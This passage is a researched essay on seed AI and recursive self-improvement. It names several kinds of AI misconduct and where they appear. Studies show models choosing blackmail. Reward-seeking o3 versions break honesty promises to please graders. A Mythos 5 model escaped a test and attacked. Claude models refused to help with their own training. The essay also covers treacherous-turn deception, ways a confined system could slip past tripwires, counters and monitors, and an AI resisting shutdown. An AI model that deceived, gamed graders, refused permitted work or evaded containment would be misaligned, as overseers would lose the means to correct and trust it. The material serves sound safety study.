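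Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 percent. The model learned much more from careful explanations than from examples that only showed the right choice.

The researchers also used a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best overall in this audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the audit results, so a developer who trained directly on a test could make a model look safe without making it much safer.

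In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers used only environments designed to make the model harmless, so it might not last through training that rewards something else.

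These results are encouraging because they suggest that training can reduce a model's lack of concern. Before the extra training, a model that chose blackmail often recognised in its reasoning that the act was ethically doubtful, then decided that its goal mattered more. After training on the advice examples, a model considered the same plan and rejected it as a betrayal of its principles. It gave more weight to what it already knew about blackmail, rather than learning a new fact.

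But the models had not fully adopted the values they learned. They answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A system can apparently learn a character's values partly as facts about someone else, which was the worry behind the comparison with an alien actress.

Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but they did not prevent Mythos 5's conduct in July. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

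*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*, published that May. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and training on the weaker ones did generalise poorly. Their success shows that transfer is possible when researchers search hard for data that produce it, but not that developers can rely on it.

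Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. As that ability grows, researchers will find it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it refrained from harm for the right reasons.

### Learning to please the grader

Training that makes a model more capable can also affect its values. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, determines which results earn reward. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically.

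*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

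The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

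The late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, whatever that was. The documents had also taught it what OpenAI's leaders wanted. It kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but this was not evidence of good values, since OpenAI's leaders supposedly preferred the opposite.

The difference between the columns is more reliable than either figure alone, because documents that discuss honesty may make a model more honest whatever they say about the grader. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers found the same upward trend in coding tests, where the invented preferences concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other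 parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning to cheat in one setting seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in other settings.

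Developers may find this tendency hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full reward and leaves training nothing to correct. The model may pursue reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. In either case, a seed AI could behave well throughout training and then stop once graders no longer had influence over it.

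*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates the advice in *Teaching Claude Why* to make safety training more varied. Variety can help a model learn a general principle instead of a narrow habit, but "do what the grader rewards" is also a general principle. Which principle the model learns may depend on how often the graders reward something their designers did not intend.

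The o3 versions were intermediate and had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the model OpenAI released. They show that training for capability can make a model give more weight to its grader, though later safety training might reverse this.

### What a successor inherits

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained on another model's text can pick up a trait that the text never mentions. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, trained another copy of the original model on the lists, and asked that copy to name its favourite animal. It chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Harmful traits can also pass to a model through data that looks harmless.

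The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose training changes the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number lists then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. If the second model starts from the same weights and learns to copy those outputs, a small training step moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether both models have moved in a similar direction, multiply the two changes together:

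Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the second model never moves away from the first model's change. It moves at least partly in the same direction, whatever the data are about, unless the change leaves the outputs unaffected.

Two models with only two weights each, all starting at 0, illustrate this. Each model's output on number lists is the sum of its weights, and its preference for owls is its first weight alone. Training raises the first model's first weight to 2, so its output on the lists also rises to 2. The usual training procedure teaches the second model to match that output by raising both of its weights to 1. Its preference for owls is now 1, half as strong as the first model's, although its training data contained only numbers.

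The same adjustment may have nothing to do with owls in a model with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally did not pass between models from different families. A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025), traced the effect to a few places in the text where models with different preferences would have written different things. It also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect.

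In the theory of goal preservation, a system passes on its goals by choosing a successor that shares them. Subliminal learning requires no such choice, and in principle it could transmit good traits as well as bad ones. But it is too fragile for a seed AI's makers to rely on, since the effect might disappear entirely if they trained a new model from fresh starting weights. The experiments also mostly concerned simple traits, such as a liking for owls, which is much simpler than a concern for people that holds up under pressure. A successor can learn what people value from ordinary books, but caring about those things is harder to pass on.

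A model could also improve its successor's values deliberately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and refined it using safety benchmark results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

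This is good evidence that AI can help correct faults that people already know how to measure. But people chose the faults and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from problems in which even the human judges may be wrong. A reliable benchmark makes it much easier to catch an agent that only appears to have fixed a fault, but no such benchmark exists for a successor's deeper motives.

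A model might also interfere with research that would change its successors' values. UK AISI tested for this general kind of misbehaviour by having Anthropic models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, partly out of concern about taking part in their own training. An open refusal is safer than secret sabotage because people can see it and give the work to someone else, but it could still slow the research needed to correct a model's values.

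No system in these experiments has gone through a takeoff, and the researchers could stop the models, edit their memories and compare them with earlier versions. During a takeoff, one generation might write the next one's training data, grade its answers and check the results, so the same mistake could affect all three. A closer test would have a model train a successor and that successor train another, with people auditing each one on questions that none of the models had seen. Even ten generations without a failure would leave a lot of uncertainty, because if each had an independent 26 percent chance of losing its good values, all ten would still keep them about 5 percent of the time.

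## What confinement can achieve before and after a takeoff

Since nobody can yet show that a seed's values will survive a takeoff, its makers may also want to limit what it can do. How well a limit works depends on how capable the confined system is. A locked server room and a few careful engineers may be enough to contain a program that writes excellent training code and is mediocre at everything else, but they may not be enough once a takeoff has made it more capable.

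### Holding a weak seed

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls such limits "capability control", as opposed to "motivation selection", which tries to give the system good goals. Besides boxing, capability control includes stunting, which restricts the system's abilities or information. It also includes tripwires, which shut the system down at signs of danger, and incentives, which make cooperation the system's best way to achieve its goals. Bostrom insists that any control be set up before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to prevent people from doing so.

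At that early stage, a box works with almost any design, including those whose makers never thought about safety, and is unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened without it. It also gives people time, because they can stop the program, examine it, edit it and run it again from the same point, as the UK researchers did when they replayed Mythos 5's attack with tools that could not reach the internet.

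The main drawback of confinement is that it makes a system less useful, which is why the UK institute had left internet access open in the original test. Customers also want connected systems. Bostrom adds that a box can give its owners a false sense of security.

Stunting a system might mean giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow set of facts. A system stunted too little may still work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. The choice is awkward for the makers of a seed AI because the obvious skill to remove, programming, is also the one they want. In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed a filter that would stop a system from ever seeing program code. Another doubted that this would work, since analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence.

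Bostrom also doubts the value of withholding facts, because a superintelligence given only data on peptide chemistry could still infer a lot about the instruments that produced the data and the society that built them. He thinks limits on hardware are more useful, at least during development, because they could slow a seed AI's growth and let its makers test it at several levels of ability.

Tripwires can monitor a system's behaviour, abilities or internal processes. One might react to an attempt to use a forbidden channel, a sudden jump in test scores, or a change in how the system represents its final goal. Monitoring internal processes could reveal a bad plan before the system acts on it, but only if people can read those processes. Bostrom thought this might be a reason to avoid opaque neural networks, which the industry then adopted. Developers now rely partly on the reasoning that models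 write out, which can mislead them, as Mythos 5's did.

A tripwire's value also depends on how people respond when it is triggered. It adds no safety if impatient managers restart the system after a token change, or alter it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire again.

Bostrom gives an unusually exact example of an incentive. Suppose engineers could build a system whose final goal is to receive certain secret number sequences, which people hold and can destroy. The first sequence is worth 99 percent of all the utility the system could ever get, the second is worth 99 percent of what remains, and so on. The system believes it has a less than 1 percent chance of losing the next sequence if it cooperates, and at least a 2 percent chance if it rebels. Cooperating is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the utility still available. If a failed rebellion leaves the system with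 nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.98, so it cooperates.

That margin is tiny, and it disappears if the system suspects that people might not deliver the promised reward. The scheme also requires people to recognise whether the system has really cooperated. Engineers would also have to give it one precisely defined final goal, which nobody knows how to do reliably with a trained network.

### The treacherous turn

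*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes a future in which driverless cars and military drones have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a seed AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and finds that it too behaves better as it gets smarter. The team lets it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its real goals once it is strong enough to win.

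A system with bad goals and enough foresight has the same reason to behave well in confinement as a good one, because both can achieve more if people trust them. Suppose a seed has a 10 percent chance of having bad goals, and a good seed always passes a test. If a bad seed is too naive to hide its goals and fails the test 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals to about 2 percent (0.02 out of 0.92). If a bad seed always recognises the test and behaves, a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent. Good conduct is therefore evidence about a weak system, but this evidence becomes less useful as the system gets better at understanding its situation.

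An AI can make a treacherous turn without first deceiving anyone. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy may give helpful answers for years, then switch to stimulating the sponsor's brain directly once it is able to. A tripwire for deceptive thoughts would find nothing during those years, because the AI would not have had any.

Bostrom also considers an AI that does not mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to build another with similar goals. It might deliberately malfunction in a way that convinces them they have learned how to make the next one safe. This is especially relevant to a seed AI, whose job is to help produce a successor.

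Ben Goertzel expects something closer to a "sordid stumble", in which a badly motivated AI gives itself away before it becomes good at deception. Recent evidence fits both predictions. Mythos 5 gave itself away during a test, but the newer models' better behaviour may depend partly on recognising tests.

A slow takeoff would give people many clumsy models to learn from, but there might be none if the takeoff is fast. Even in a slow takeoff, developers could waste the opportunity by training away the failures they can see without changing the underlying goal.

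### Controlled ascent

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which a self-improving system pauses until its programmers have caught up. A takeoff becomes possible when a system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither condition depends on how much its makers have taught it about values, so a system could be capable of taking off long before its goals are ready.

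Yudkowsky was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk of a takeoff when Lenat first ran Eurisko. Manhattan Project physicists took seriously a reported three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and later published the calculations that ruled it out. Eurisko's only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible, which nobody knew for certain at the time.

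The simplest form of controlled ascent is a counter. It goes up by one whenever the system improves a rule of thumb, adjusts a setting successfully or makes a discovery. Programmers press a button to confirm that they have looked the system over, and this clears the improvements made up to that point. Yudkowsky suggested these figures:

| Unchecked improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None, since this is a normal day's work |
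| 10,000 | An optional early warning to the programmers |
| 50,000 | The system stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | In a moderately advanced system, separate emergency code forces a shutdown |

The extra 1,000 improvements allow for automatic learning that continues after the system has stopped trying to improve. At the normal pace, the count would take 50 days to reach 50,000, so the programmers could take a two-week holiday without triggering a pause. If they were at their desks and saw 10,000 improvements an hour, they could keep pressing the button to let the system run.

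Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the count after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour. If the pace started at the normal 42 improvements an hour and doubled every hour, the count would pass 50,000 after a little over ten hours, and the next 1,000 improvements would take less than a minute and a half. Programmers alerted at 50,000 would probably not arrive before the shutdown.

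The counter measures the number of improvements, not their size, so it would miss a system that made one enormous improvement or reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. A participant in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion suggested a pause based on results instead. The AI would stop and wait for instructions once it was 99.95 percent sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1 percent. This would limit the damage from a bad objective if people could recognise the damage at that point.

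### Why the system has to agree

A seed AI can rewrite the counter because the counter is part of its code. A system that did not know what the counter was for might delete it as a bug. A more perceptive system might notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and treat this as a fault to repair. Neither would have to be hostile to its makers. Yudkowsky therefore considered mechanical safeguards suitable only for primitive systems. A more advanced system must have its own reason to keep the safeguard, so the safeguard has to serve the system's goals.

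His proposed reason is that a well-motivated system wants to improve so that it can do more good, but improving too far without outside checks might damage its goals. In his illustration, each further improvement is worth +1,000 to the system while the checks keep up, −100 after 50,000 improvements, and −10,000 after 51,000. Past 50,000, the system keeps its earlier improvements but no longer wants to make more.

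Yudkowsky thought a young AI could conclude that it should accept restrictions by thinking about itself in the third person. It would recommend precautions for another new, untested AI of a similar design, so it should recommend the same ones when it examines its own code. Suppose a restriction reduces the value a sound system produces by 1 unit, but prevents a loss of 100 units if the system turns out to be damaged. A system that shares its makers' goals should accept the restriction if it thinks the chance of damage is more than about 1 percent. The restriction also has to bind the system's later self, even if that later self disagrees, because the restriction is meant to guard against a later self that is damaged.

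This argument would not persuade a seed with the wrong goal. The approval-seeker described earlier might pretend to agree, but it would gain nothing by waiting for programmers who might correct it. Controlled ascent therefore works best with a system that is already mostly trustworthy.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that, in most cases, a system that fully understood the purpose of a pause would probably have good enough goals to take off without one. The proposal mainly helps systems at an earlier stage, which can accept a good reason to wait but could not have thought of it themselves. Such a system has to treat what its programmers say as evidence about what it should want, and believe that it could be mistaken.

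He also thought a pause had to be temporary, because a system with good goals would eventually see no justification for further delay. The pause would have to be short compared with the project's lead over less careful rivals. Company thresholds for adding safeguards or stopping are similar, except that people have to do the stopping.

### A weaker seed is not always safer

A weak seed is easier to confine, but Yudkowsky worries that a very stupid one could not carry lasting values through a takeoff. That is a reason against starting with the weakest system that can improve itself. A program with no concept of a person, for example, could not understand a request to wait for its programmers. Engineers might confine such a program perfectly until the takeoff began without having given it any values that would last.

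An inefficient seed could have a larger takeoff because, as Yudkowsky argued in 1998, it has more spare capacity to gain. As computers improve, a less intelligent system could also begin a takeoff. Delay would therefore not necessarily make the problem easier.

A footnote to his remark about a stupid seed refers readers to controlled ascent, which suggests a partial remedy. People could use a pause to teach the system more before it went further. Today's language models already know a lot about people, which makes this danger less likely. But a developer who removed that knowledge to make a model easier to confine might bring the danger back.

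### After the takeoff

Yudkowsky thought that once a takeoff was over, a superintelligence with bad goals would probably be a total loss for humanity, even in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement would be impractical if the confined system thought a million times faster than the people guarding it. If a guard took one minute to consider a message, the system would have the equivalent of almost two years to prepare for the reply.

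*the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by Chalmers, describes a more hopeful plan. Chalmers thought the most plausible route to AI far beyond human level was simulated evolution, and that the safest place for it was a virtual world that people created and monitored. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that reveals that the world is a simulation. But in his 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence in a virtual world "almost certainly will" escape if it wants to.

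Modern training makes it especially hard to keep a system ignorant of the outside world. A network that learns from human writing knows about computers, AI companies and safety tests, and may suspect that its surroundings are simulated. Bostrom thought this suspicion could sometimes help, because an AI with modest goals might cooperate in case it was in a simulation whose creators rewarded cooperation. But in the Mythos 5 incident, a similar belief helped the model justify its attack.

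A box that nothing could ever leave would be safe but useless. Bostrom points out that even watching the system lets information out, and a system that expects to be watched can choose what to show its observers. If people ask a confined superintelligence for a new drug, make the drug from the formula it gives them, and millions take it, the system has changed the world without leaving the box.

The danger of using a confined system's answers depends on whether people can check them. People can use a computer to check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but a drug might pass its trials and cause harm years later. The system's keepers could allow only yes-or-no answers, each of which carries one bit of information. But 20 such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities (2^20 = 1,048,576), so a long series of questions can still lead people to a plan the system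 chose.

Some critics think these fears overlook the off switch. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted Bostrom to consider more seriously cutting the power, at the power station if necessary, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they dislike. These responses are reasonable for a seed that runs in one building and has visibly gone wrong. But after a treacherous turn, people may not realise that anything is wrong until the system no longer depends on that building.

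Even successful confinement may only delay a takeoff, because, as the reading group's guide notes, somebody less careful could build an unconfined system that overtakes the confined one. More optimistically, the guide adds that a confined AI might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation first. A political scientist in the discussion objected to the guide's frequent use of "we", since rival governments, and even rival agencies within one government, would not all take the same care.

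### The computability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible even in theory. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

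Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm-checker, which always finishes and always says correctly whether a program will harm people. It could be used as follows:

1. Take any program *T*, and run it where it cannot affect anything outside.
2. Write a larger program that first runs *T* and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker whether the larger program is harmful. The answer is yes if *T* stops and no if it runs forever.

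A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent, so a perfect test for the end of a takeoff is impossible too.

Despite the paper's title, the proof does not depend on how capable the program is. The larger program could be a few lines long and have no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. One with five internal states writes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, the behaviour of about 40 other programs of that size was still unsettled. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a box to work before takeoff and fail afterwards.

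The theorem also does not show that every box must fail. By the paper's definition, a control strategy has to stop harmful actions *and* allow everything else, so a machine that is permanently off doesn't count as contained. The theorem does not rule out a cautious guard that refuses any program it cannot prove safe within an hour, though such a guard would turn away many harmless programs. People can also settle particular cases when no general method exists. In 2024, for example, volunteers completed a computer-checked proof that the five-state program above is the champion.

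Alfonseca and colleagues reply that current methods of proof work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. An AI that helped with epidemics or poverty would need far more freedom and far more information about the world. This is a serious practical objection, but it shows only that the task is difficult, not that it is impossible. They also acknowledge that people safely run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees, and that we cannot use computability theory to determine whether the same will be true of superintelligence.

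### When the model writes its successor's code

Most of these proposals separate the system from people. But when a model writes the code that trains its successor, engineers deliberately take its work out of confinement. They run its code on the computers that produce the next model, and may also use its data and its judgements of test results. A confined model can therefore shape a successor that has never been confined.

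Confinement would therefore have to cover the model's work too. People could review the code before running it, and keep the successor in its own box until others had tested it. This is possible while they still understand the work, but models already write code faster than people can review it. Running unreviewed code is like the programmers in Yudkowsky's scheme pressing the button that resets the counter without checking anything first.

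A modern counter would also need a different unit. Thousands of small code changes may matter less than one better training method, and most of them have no effect until somebody trains a new model, so a large training run is a more natural place to stop. People can also enforce a limit on chips from outside the model, so the model cannot delete the limit while cleaning up its own code. This advantage shrinks if the model also maintains the software that allocates the chips.

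Switching off a model does not remove its influence on a successor that has already learned from its work. To undo that influence, a company would have to know which code and data came from the model, replace whatever it no longer trusted, and retrain the successor. If several generations had passed, it might have to go back to the last model whose training people had properly checked.

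## Capability thresholds and proposals to slow down

A capability threshold is a level of ability or speed-up at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. It serves the same purpose as the counter in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, but it works only if people notice they have reached it and then do what they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI research, and in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had reached its own threshold.

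### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models might become able to do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic requires all of the following:

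- It must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other causes such as more staff or more chips.
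- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

A doubling means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, multiplying "effective" computing power by 9. A year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

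OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

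Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

The companies promise quite different things when a model reaches these levels:

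| Threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for problems; systematic tests of Claude's behaviour; risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls that meet its High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
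| Google DeepMind, either level | Stronger protection for the model's weights, and a safety review before public release or large-scale internal use |

Of these, only OpenAI's Critical level calls for an automatic halt, and it is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's test of speed but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

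GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy also committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The present policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has trained them, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. If it has, or will soon have, a model over the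 threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The condition about competitors may never be met in an industry with two or three close rivals.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It criticized flaws in Anthropic's staff survey and said the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research enough to be dangerous before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests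 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

METR also asked for indicators that would change earlier. This became important within months, when Anthropic's August report put the acceleration just below the relevant threshold. In the same report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It did not plan to release a more powerful internal model called Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly, and a model withheld from customers can still help build the next one.

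METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. On the same day as the review, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled by October, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

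Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to file a description of its business and its risks. Zinner compares three versions of this filing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
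| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the future models it expected |

The 10 November version dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it only expects. Outsiders cannot check that expectation because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

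A declaration based on forecasts is still better than one that comes too late, because it gives the company time to prepare. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to delay it. But it is unclear what the declaration changed. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page, the July version was still current.

Some of the promised work was under way before the declaration. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, or ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The system was meant to match or beat the combined findings of hundreds of outside bounty hunters. The project concerned chemical and biological weapons, so it does little to show whether Claude can safely develop its own successor.

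Anthropic's most relevant promise for a seed AI is to log and inspect all critical development work, which it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic warned investors that it might lose sight of parts of its own research as Claude did more of it. But AI would do much of the inspecting, so the company would rely on models to find problems in the work of other models, perhaps including copies of themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already contains a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. To address this danger, Anthropic advises developers across the industry to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their safety.

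Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, adds that the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Such a rule would come closer to limiting the self-improvement loop than anything in the July version of the policy.

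### What a threshold should measure

A developer could watch for a seed AI by measuring how well its models do on tests of research skill, how much of the developer's research they carry out, or how fast they are improving. These measures respond at different times and can be disputed on different grounds.

Tests give the earliest warning, because a developer can run them on a new model before anybody uses it for real work. They can even show that a model is ready to automate a task the company still gives to people. But a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but METR had to rely partly on past trends and on information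 from Anthropic. On a more open-ended task, the model had chosen poor measures of success, a weakness that does not show up on tasks with a fixed answer.

The problem has since got worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure in public models. When a model passes every test, its developer learns only the minimum level of its skill.

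The share of work that AI does responds a little later, because staff first have to adopt a model. This measure has the advantage of coming from real work, but it depends on how work is counted. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try, and AI now writes 80 percent of the code. AI's share is then 80 percent of the coding, 40 percent of the old working day, and none of the deciding. A company could choose whichever figure suited it. The share can also stay low until shortly before a takeoff if the last tasks to be automated are the bottlenecks.

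Speed of progress is the measure closest to what people fear, since it counts only gains that produce better models. It is also the slowest to respond. Suppose a company measures its progress over the previous 12 months, and its pace doubles on 1 January. At the end of June, the measured pace is only 1.5 times the old one. It does not reach double until the end of December, when the company has already made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

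Speed is also the easiest of the three to dispute. To find that AI has doubled the pace, someone must choose an index of ability and a period for comparison, then estimate what would have happened without AI. Each choice can move the result above or below the threshold, as the range of estimates for Anthropic shows. A company can dispute a 1.9-fold speed-up while accepting all the data, whereas it can dispute a test score only by arguing that the test is bad.

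Developers can combine several measures. Strong test results could lead to closer monitoring, a rising share of automated work could bring in outside reviewers, and faster progress could trigger the most expensive safeguards. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger milder versions of the same safeguards.

The standard of proof matters as much as the measure. A company can act once it has shown that a model is over a threshold, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model is under it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts disagreed about whether the incident met OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. One thought the level might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, while another, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy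 Network, said that OpenAI had to explain its threshold if the incident did not meet it. For a later model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. Under this stricter standard, uncertainty is enough to require precautions, so the company does not first have to settle whether the model meets the definition.

### Who decides

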